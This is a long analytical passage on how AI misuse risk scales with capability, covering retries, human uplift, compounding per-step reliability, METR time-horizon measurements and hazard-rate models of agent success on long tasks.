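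The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, but an AI system that fails a task once is often likely to fail it again. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, Anthropic's Opus made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. It failed every attempt on eight tasks and succeeded every time on six. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, which is below Opus's actual average, it would be expected to fail every attempt on only about one task. Eight failures don't prove that a task is impossible, since even a 30% chance of success would produce them about 6% of the time. But the results do show that putting an average success rate into the formula can't be relied on to give the right answer for a particular task.

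Retries are worth much less when failure is dangerous for the attacker. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt exposes the attacker and ends the campaign. An attacker who continues until success or exposure eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + d × (1 − p)).

For a 3% chance per attempt, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
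| 1% | 76% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 100% | 3% |

In the last row only the first attempt counts, so the success rate on a single attempt is the right measure. In the study by Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change in the simulated experts' estimates, and the experts gave the risk of detection as one reason. This is weak evidence about real criminals, but the reasoning is sound.

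Time limits retries too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes that a novice must work for at least two weeks before the effort counts as an attempt at making a pathogen. At that rate, 100 attempts by one person would take almost four years. The person also has to recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether a login worked, but someone in a laboratory may need further tests to find out what they have made.

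### People who supply the missing steps

A system that completes nine steps of a ten-step task but always fails the tenth scores zero on a pass-or-fail test. For a person who can do the tenth step, it is nearly as useful as a system that can do all ten.

The number of such people can increase long before the system can finish any task alone. In a made-up example, a million people want to complete a task with five difficult steps. One in ten can do any given step, independently of whether they can do the others. Without AI, ten people can do all five. A system that reliably does one step raises that number to 100, and each further step it can do multiplies the number by ten, up to the full million when it can do all five. A test of the system working alone would record no successes until that point.

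*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) criticized benchmarks for testing either chatbots answering questions or agents working with no supervision, although much real use falls between these extremes. It warned that without tests involving people, researchers might underestimate how useful agents are. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "assisted evaluation" to fill this gap. Testers first run an agent alone, then let a user help, and record how much help the agent needs to succeed. Partial credit can then be defined by how much human work is left.

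The remaining work can also be priced. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a fall in the cost of stages that used to require money, time or rare expertise. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians track grocery prices to measure inflation. They also concluded that AI mostly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale. That conclusion is dated because it rests on tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 problems, but the price index doesn't depend on it. An attack that costs $100,000 in expert labour attracts fewer people than one that costs $10,000, whether or not any AI can carry it out alone.

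Help with some steps may do little if another step remains very hard. Anterola and colleagues note that AI could make the informational parts of a biological attack much easier while the physical parts kept the overall chance of success low. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing one stage from 10% to 90%. If the chance of completing all the other stages is one in a million, the overall chance rises ninefold, but only to nine in ten million. They also warn against the opposite mistake of treating a stage as a single obstacle when there are several ways around it. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%.

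The made-up example is also awkward for the graded view. Each step multiplied the number of capable people by ten, which looks steady on a logarithmic scale, but the last step added 900,000 people and all the earlier ones together added fewer than 100,000. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise testers to look for abilities that remove a critical bottleneck, solve the hardest part of the work or allow an attack to scale. Removing a bottleneck can change the risk greatly, even after help with the easier parts has grown gradually for a long time.

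### Targets of different difficulty

If Barak's athlete is consistent, raising their average jump from 90 to 110 centimetres takes them from almost never clearing the one-metre hurdle to almost always clearing it. But if they face a thousand hurdles whose heights average one metre, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the same improvement raises the share they clear only from about 31% to 69%. Each hurdle still has a sharp threshold, but the thresholds differ, so the share cleared rises gradually.

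Computer networks differ in the same way. An attacker too weak to breach a large bank can still breach a small firm with old software and no security staff. Murray and colleagues estimate that better AI greatly increases the number of successful ransomware attacks on small companies but only modestly increases the number on large ones. Their estimates come from a model rather than a count of attacks, but they are what one would expect if easier targets fall first.

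Mathematics problems provide better evidence for this kind of blending. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), whose first and last authors also wrote the mirage paper, examined repeated attempts by small language models at 128 problems. On each problem, the chance of still having no solution fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all the problems, it fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a small group of very hard problems remained unsolved after many attempts.

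The share of problems left unsolved can fall gradually with more attempts even when each problem's own chance of remaining unsolved falls steeply. A problem with a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt has only about a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. But if the chances for different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of remaining unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so a tenth of the problems remain after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives similar power laws for a broad class of mixtures of easy and hard problems.

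However, all-or-nothing outcomes blend into a graded risk only if their thresholds differ, and shared technology can bring those thresholds together. If thousands of companies run the same program, one working exploit may open all of them to attack in the same week, however different they are in size and wealth, because they share a single threshold for that attack.

### A catastrophe is not an average

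Righetti's figure of 14,000 expected deaths is an average that no actual year would resemble. In the model, an attack that grows into an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people, and nearly every year has no deaths. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can plan around the average because good and bad luck mostly cancel out, but nothing would offset an epidemic in the year it happened.

The probability is still graded. A 1.0% yearly risk is worse than a 0.15% risk, and it is worth spending money to lower it to 0.15%. But people would have great difficulty noticing if the risk rose nearly sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because ten years would most likely still pass without such an epidemic. The chance of that would fall only from 98.5% to 90%. By contrast, if the success rate of a common fraud doubles, the number of victims soon doubles too, and banks and the police can react.

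This makes a smooth curve much less reassuring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that developers cannot wait to see a severe harm before deciding how to prevent it. If the risk is graded but nobody can observe it directly, people have to rely on capability tests and forecasts, and it is difficult to choose the right score for those.

### A release reaches everybody at once

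Risk changes smoothly with ability in the curves above, but it changes in steps over time, because the ability available to attackers changes when developers release models. Righetti estimates that AI coaching raises the number of people who could engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. If a single release provided that coaching, most of the increase could come as quickly as people learned to use the model.

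Users of one model also share its weaknesses. If it can't do a certain step, thousands of people who depend on it will fail at that step, and a new version that can do it will help them all at once. Adding up many people's outcomes smooths the curve only if those people cross their thresholds at different times.

Developers have some control over how abruptly risk rises. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for how widely a model is available, which they set at 1 for public access through an API. In their illustration, public access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, adds about $68 billion a year in expected cyber harm. Safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to roughly 1.5% of the public level to keep that harm below $1 billion. The dollar figures deserve little weight because they chose many of the inputs and left out the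 benefits to defenders. But the factor is useful because it shows how a developer could make risk rise gradually by admitting users in stages. The developer loses that option once anyone can download the model because, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes, it can no longer revoke access.

### When nobody skilled is needed

The argument about missing steps depends on having a skilled person to supply them. Skilled people are scarce, they get tired, and they may refuse or talk to the police. If a system needs ten hours of an expert's time per attack, an expert working 40 hours a week can run four attacks a week. If it needs one hour, the expert can run 40, and if it needs six minutes, 400. Up to this point, the number of attacks rises steeply but continuously as the time needed per attack falls.

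Going from six minutes to none lets someone with no expertise, and no expert friends, carry out an attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people. For example, a person who can use one car as a weapon today might use a fleet in future. The number of attacks also stops depending on the number of attackers. Anterola and colleagues treat the extra attacks due to AI as a fraction of today's number, but they acknowledge that this may be too low if systems can attack on their own at machine speed. Computing power and money would then limit the number of attacks.

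This is the strongest of the replies because it identifies a real change, which occurs when the unaided system's pass-or-fail score first rises above zero. But at that point the system may succeed only once in a thousand attempts, and a success may cost more than hiring a criminal. The set of people who could attack would change suddenly, while the number of actual attacks might rise gradually afterward as reliability improved and prices fell.

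### Which harms fit which view

The graded view is stronger for harms made up of many small incidents, such as phishing, payment fraud and routine malware. Attempts are cheap, targets vary, a person can fix whatever the system gets wrong, and no single success accounts for most of the harm. In the illustration by Anterola and colleagues, about 73% of the added cyber harm comes from this kind of crime, though they say the large share reflects their own modelling choices. A model can do a great deal of damage by making each scam slightly more convincing, even if it doesn't pass any dramatic test.

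The all-or-nothing view is stronger for harms that are rare, very large and hard to repeat, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that disables a country's power grid. Few people attempt them, each attempt is expensive, and one success can do more harm than everything else combined. Suppose ordinary scams cost $100 million a year, and one possible attack would cost $1 billion. If the yearly chance of that attack jumps from zero to 50%, expected harm jumps from $100 million to $600 million, and the thousands of scams don't make that increase any more gradual.

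Some attacks combine steps that can be retried with steps that can't. An attacker can practise on a private copy of a program as often as money allows, without anyone noticing the failures, but may get only one chance to use the finished exploit against a guarded network. Retries let an AI system help find the exploit well before the system is reliable, while the final attempt has to work the first time.

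Even people who accept that risk is graded may want a clear line for decisions. Gekker and colleagues prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds, partly because experts should be able to agree from the results whether a model has crossed one. Anterola and colleagues measure risk as expected harm, but they deliberately make the lowest of their proposed cyber thresholds binary. Enhanced safeguards begin once a model's rate of completing an entire simulated attack on a company network is distinguishable from zero, which in practice takes one complete run. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack on each run would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in a ten-run test and a 92% chance in a fifty-run test, so they insist on fixing the number of runs in advance.

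## How sharply success on a long task rises as each step gets more reliable

Suppose an attack on a company network takes 32 steps, and the attacker gains nothing unless every step works. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the whole attack only about once in 29 attempts.

That figure depends on two assumptions. The system has the same chance p of getting each step right, whatever happened on the steps before, and it never repairs a mistake. The chances for the separate steps then multiply, as those for separate tokens did in the derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues, so for n steps

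success = p^n.

| Chance of getting one step right | Success on 32 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 52% | 13% |
| 99% | 72% | 37% |

A tester who checked a hundred single steps could easily fail to tell a system that gets 95% of steps right from one that gets 98% right. On the 32-step attack, the first succeeds about one time in five and the second more than half the time.

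Real agents break both assumptions. If steps were independent, GPT-5.5 would complete about 35% of the 20-part tasks on *APIFlow-Bench* (2026). It completed 73%, though lenient grading may explain part of the gap. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline for comparison, and this one is simple enough to show exactly where a jump in the success rate comes from.

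### Why small gains lengthen tasks so much

People have drawn opposite conclusions from p^n. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the pessimistic one, that language models seem bound to fail on anything long, and traces it partly to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, only 37% of its 100-token answers are entirely right, and longer answers do worse.

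Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula and ask how long a task a system can complete at a chosen success rate s. They call this length the horizon, H. By definition,

p^H = s.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A system that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, on one of about 693.

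When p is close to 1, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p, and the formula for the 50% horizon becomes

H ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Getting from 10 steps to 20 requires raising p from 93.3% to 96.6%, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. The next doubling, to 40 steps, requires only 1.7 points, and the one after that 0.9. Going from 320 steps to 640 requires only 0.1. Someone who tracked only single-step accuracy would think progress had nearly stopped, even while the length of task the system could complete kept doubling.

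Sinha and colleagues also calculate that, near perfect accuracy, a small fixed gain in p lengthens the horizon in proportion to 1/(1 − p)². When p is 90%, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step. The same gain from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 346 steps. LeCun's formula is therefore a weak argument for a permanent limit on long tasks, because it implies one only if the error rate stops falling, though the algebra doesn't guarantee that the rate will keep falling.

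### The same rise on two axes

Whether success on a long task jumps depends on what it is plotted against. The calculation below is original to this reference, so it is shown in full. It treats the rise from 10% to 90% success as the jump and works out how much has to change for a system to make that rise.

For a long task, p^n is very close to e^(−E), where

E = n × (1 − p)

is the number of errors to expect over the whole task if the system kept going after each one. Success reaches 10% when E has fallen to 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), and it reaches 90% when E has fallen to 0.105.

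First plot success against p. Since E is n times the error rate, the error rate has to fall from 2.30/n to 0.105/n. The width of the band is

(2.30 − 0.105) / n ≈ 2.2 / n.

In a 100-step task, the chance of success rises from about 10% to about 90% as the reliability of each step, p, increases from 97.7% to 99.9%. In a 1,000-step task, the same rise happens between 99.77% and 99.99%. Plotted against p, the rise gets steeper as tasks get longer, and for a very long task it looks almost vertical.

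Now plot success against time, and let the error rate halve at a steady pace. E halves at the same pace, because n is fixed for a given task. To get from 10% to 90%, E has to shrink by a factor of 2.30/0.105, or about 21.9. The number of halvings this takes is

log₂(21.9) ≈ 4.4.

The length of the task has dropped out. A 100-step task and a 10,000-step task both take about 4.4 halvings to go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. (For very short tasks the approximation is a little off, and ten steps take 4.3.)

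Each time E halves, the success rate rises to its square root. A system that completes a task 1% of the time will complete it 10% of the time after one halving, then 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93% after further halvings. The sequence is the same for tasks of any length. A single halving never adds more than 25 percentage points, the gain from 25% to 50%.

The length of a task affects when its success rate rises. The table shows this for an imaginary system whose error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every seven months.

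| Steps in the task | Reaches 10% success | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | month 15 | month 27 | month 46 | 31 months |
| 1,000 | month 38 | month 50 | month 69 | 31 months |
| 10,000 | month 61 | month 73 | month 92 | 31 months |

Longer tasks cross later, not faster. Each tenfold increase in length delays the rise by 3.3 halvings, or 23 months at this pace.

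Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, prove a similar result for model size. If errors fall as a power of size with exponent α, a model must be k^(1/α) times as large to reach a given success rate when k parts must all be right instead of one. The made-up family of models in the first section follows this rule with an α of about 0.3, so an answer with four times as many tokens needed about 100 times as many parameters.

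### How long 4.4 halvings take

To convert halvings into months, we need to know how fast error rates fall. Nobody has measured this directly for steps in general, but we can estimate it from the lengths of tasks that AI agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tracks agents on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time an expert needs, the error rate per step halves each time the time horizon doubles.

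METR (2026) found that the 50% time horizon has doubled about every 196 days (roughly seven months) since 2019. The estimated doubling time was 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023, and only 89 days for models since 2024. If the failure rate per step halves each time the horizon doubles, success on a given long task rises from 10% to 90% in about 31 months at the seven-month pace, 18 months at the four-month pace, and 13 months at the 89-day pace.

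The doubling times behind these figures seem fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The link between human time and difficulty is weaker. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between 2 and 30 minutes, doubling the time horizon would therefore require cutting the error rate by much less than half.

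The pace may also change, or differ outside METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). If error rates began to halve every two months, the whole rise would take about nine months.

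### Abrupt for whom

A rise is abrupt for someone if it ends before they can respond, so an 18-month rise may be abrupt for one person but not for another.

METR says that one of its time-horizon evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, so evaluators have time for dozens of them in 18 months. But success is easy to miss while it is still rare. METR runs each task six times. An agent with a 1% chance of completing a particular long task would fail all six runs 94% of the time. After its error rate halves, its chance of success would be 10%, and it would still fail all six runs 53% of the time. By the square-root rule, success goes from 0.1% to 10% in only 1.6 halvings, which take 11 months at the slower pace and 6 at the faster. If a developer skips a release and the next model has a quarter of the old error rate, success on a task could rise from 1% to 32% between consecutive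 tests.

Evaluators also need tasks long enough that models sometimes fail them. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities it tests as getting harder to measure.

Defenders' response times vary much more. A software company that can release a fix in a few weeks has time to respond even to the 18-month rise. For a hospital whose scanners run on software that nobody has updated for ten years, even the 31-month rise is too abrupt. The hospital's best chance is to start preparing before the success rate rises, but then it has to spend money on a danger that a pass-or-fail test still scores at zero.

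Both rises are fast compared with the pace of lawmaking. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply later still. If a legislature moved at that speed and began work when AI systems completed some dangerous task 10% of the time, the systems would pass 90% before it finished, even if error rates halved only every seven months. Lawmakers could avoid this by passing a general law early and letting a regulator that can act within months set the thresholds.

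### What makes the rise faster

The rise in success still takes about 4.4 halvings when some steps fail far more often than others, as long as all their error rates halve together, because the expected number of errors then halves too. The rise is faster when a step that was holding back all the others suddenly improves.

A system that gets each of 99 steps right 99.9% of the time, but a 100th step right only 2% of the time, completes the whole task 1.8% of the time. Halving the error rate on the 99 easy steps would raise that only to 1.9%. If a new technique instead raises only the hard step's success rate, to 98%, the system completes the task 89% of the time. When one step is the bottleneck, a single release can therefore bring a gain that would take about five halvings of the error rate, or nearly three years at the slower pace, if every step improved steadily.

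Companies' use of an agent can also jump, even if its success rate rises gradually. A company that won't rely on an agent until it succeeds 90% of the time doesn't use it at any point during the 18 or 31 months of the rise, and then may hand over all the work at once, much as firms do in the economic model by Demirer and colleagues. If many companies set their thresholds between 80% and 90%, nearly all of them would switch within 1.1 halvings, or four to eight months.

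People who need a higher success rate have to wait longer before they can use an AI system. In the model, going from 50% success to 99% takes 6.1 halvings of the expected number of errors, which has to fall by a factor of 69. An attacker who is content to succeed one time in ten could use a system 7.8 halvings before a business that requires 99% success on a task of the same length. That is a lead of 31 months at the faster pace and 55 at the slower. Nobody knows how large the lead is in practice, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure accurately. But a system can be useful for harm long before most people regard it as reliable.

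### What checking, repair and spare steps do

The simple model treats every mistake as fatal, but in most real work some mistakes can be fixed. Suppose that an agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. On a 100-step task, success then rises from 10% to 90% as per-step reliability p goes from 77% to 99%, a range ten times as wide as without repair. Over time, however, repair only makes the rise start earlier. It begins 3.3 halvings of the error rate sooner and still takes 4.4 halvings, as long as the share of errors repaired stays the same. If the share that escapes repair halves along with the error rate, the rise takes only 2.2 halvings, because the two improvements compound.

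*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes repair in more detail, using a model with three states: on track, in error but recoverable, and irreversibly failed. In an example with invented numbers, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of making an error at each step. After an error, each further step has a 5% chance of making the damage irreversible. With no repair, the agent has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without irreversible failure. If it also has a 25% chance at each step of finding and fixing the error, that chance rises to about 60%. The agent makes errors just as often as before, but each one now has only about a one-in-six chance of becoming irreversible before the agent fixes it. A tester who measures only how often an agent makes errors could therefore badly misjudge how often it finishes.

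Checking every step by vote has a stranger effect. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task into single steps and ask a language model for each one repeatedly, until some answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

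If a model is wrong 1% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes for a task with s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of steps.

The researchers tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Their version had 20 disks and took more than a million moves. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now outdated model, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. It made every move correctly. It also threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these tended to contain mistakes that the model repeated across votes. Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at each step and the errors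 are mostly independent. The puzzle made both conditions easier to meet because the researchers supplied the strategy and each step had one correct move, whereas few attacks or research projects can be divided into such clear steps.

Where voting works, success rises more gradually as per-step reliability, p, increases, but more sharply with each halving of the model's error rate. Without voting, success on a million-step task rises from 10% to 90% over a range of p about two millionths wide. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, Meyerson and colleagues' formula gives a range from about 98.7% to 99.5%. But each halving of the model's own error rate then cuts the error rate after voting by a factor of eight, so the same rise takes only about 1.5 halvings, or ten months at the slower pace and six at the faster.

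Allowing a few mistakes has the same effect. If a 100-step task can still succeed with up to two failed steps, the band widens from 2.2 percentage points to about 4, but the rise takes 2.3 halvings of the per-step error rate instead of 4.4. This is because a task with no room for error can fail through one unlucky step, even when errors are rare. Some slack makes luck matter less, so success depends more on whether the system's average reliability is high enough, as with Barak's consistent athlete.

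Other steps don't matter at all, because the agent can skip them or get them wrong without consequence. If only 10 of 100 steps are necessary, the task behaves like a 10-step task and crosses 3.3 halvings sooner. Arbuzov and colleagues build a model of text generation on this idea. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, which carry most of the risk, and the rest, which the surrounding text makes easy:

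success ≈ (1 − key error rate)^k × (1 − other error rate)^(n − k).

They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. They suggest that the number of these tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the text, n, and may even stop growing. If it stops, and errors on the other tokens become negligible, a text ten times as long is no less likely to be right, and longer tasks would no longer go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding later than shorter ones. They admit that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The idea is also more plausible for an essay, where most words follow from the ones before, than for a computer break-in where each new machine brings its own obstacles.

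The rise in success takes longer when some necessary steps improve more slowly than the rest. Suppose the error rate halves every seven months on most steps but every 14 months on a few. Those few eventually account for nearly all the remaining errors, and the rise can take up to 62 months. A step that doesn't improve at all limits the success rate of the whole task. If an attack depends on an employee opening an attachment, and one employee in five does, no more than 20% of single attempts will succeed, however reliable the AI system becomes at everything else.

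## Whether real AI agents fail the way the simple model says

The figure of 4.4 halvings is based on the assumptions that every step of a task carries the same risk and that an agent never recovers from a mistake. METR's tests are the best available check on both. They cover tasks that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a day of work, so they show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

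### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures each task's length by hiring professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable time. The professionals start with no background knowledge of the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who knew the code.

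An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. A March 2026 note by METR gives a formula that is equivalent to

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

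A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be very far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
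|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 70 minutes | 10% |

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and added its warning about measurements above that length. Estimates below that length were already uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from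 about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and says the sample of human testers is small and biased. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

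### A constant hazard rate

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. It has a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, is always the same. (The minutes are those a person would need, since agents work at different speeds.) Success then falls with length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

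success(t) = 0.5^(t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. This is p^n again, with minutes in place of steps.

The formula explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both days. The formula also predicts other horizons from the 50% horizon alone. The 80% horizon should be about a third as long, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

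For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise. Across the models, the constant-hazard curve seemed to fit about as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of necessary steps and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

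People did not follow the formula. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would leave a success rate of only 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, apparently by mistake, which understates how badly the formula fits.)

METR's choice of tasks also makes this a demanding test. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. It therefore leaves out the jobs that most obviously consist of independent steps, and favours work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

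### A declining hazard rate

Gus Hamilton then tested Ord's proposal formally by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, the shape k:

success(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

This is Ord's formula when k is 1. A k below 1 means that the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, with most values near 0.6, and that it was about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He found it convincing that every model departed from 1 in the same direction, even though a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

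The shape makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon:

| Length of task | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The simple model therefore overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a 10% chance of completing a 40-hour task if its hazard rate were constant, but a 24% chance if k were 0.6.

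The declining hazard rate also changes how long the rise from 10% to 90% takes. Ord notes that k has barely changed as models have improved, and that almost all the progress has come from stretching the whole curve towards longer tasks. Success on a given task therefore depends only on how T compares with the task's length. For success to rise from 10% to 90%, (t/T)^k has to shrink by the same factor of 21.9 as the expected number of errors did in the simple model, so T has to grow by a factor of

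21.9^(1/k).

With k at 1, that is 21.9, or 4.4 doublings. With k at 0.6, it is about 171, or 7.4 doublings.

| For a task that takes a person 40 hours | Constant hazard rate | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon when the agent succeeds 10% of the time | 12 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 50% horizon when the agent succeeds 90% of the time | 263 hours | 924 hours |
| Doublings in between | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Time, if the horizon doubles every seven months | 31 months | 52 months |
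| Time, if it doubles every four months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Time, if it doubles every 89 days | 13 months | 22 months |

This weakens the claim that success on long tasks rises abruptly. With k at 0.6, no single doubling of the horizon adds more than 15 percentage points to the success rate, compared with 25 under the simple model. METR's own curve also rises slowly. Its width is 6.3/β doublings, or about 6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 for Opus 4.6.

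But a slower rise also starts earlier. In the example, agents reach a 10% success rate on the 40-hour task when their horizon is 5.4 hours instead of 12, more than one doubling sooner. Agents that succeed one time in ten therefore arrive earlier than the simple model predicts, and agents that succeed 90% of the time arrive later. The extra time helps lawmakers less than they might hope. If they began work when agents reached 10% and took 40 months, the time the EU took over its AI Act, agents would be succeeding about 81% of the time when they finished, even if the horizon doubled only every seven months.

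The shape is uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, so many tasks are labelled with the wrong length. If some tasks labelled as one hour really take three hours and others take twenty minutes, success will seem to fall more gradually with length than it does. These errors lower the measured k and make the rise look slower than it is.

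Occasional failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect, because METR's curve has to flatten to accommodate them. When METR replaced the results for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The gap between the two horizons in the first table, which is wider for the Opus models than even a k of 0.6 would predict, may therefore be due in large part to a few failures on easy tasks. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k because of that gap, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate of its k was close to those for other agents.

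### Single tasks can change quickly while the average changes slowly

METR records whether each attempt passed but not when the agent went wrong, and it compares short tasks with long ones. A hazard rate that seems to decline during a task may therefore come from differences between tasks, as Ord warned in 2025.

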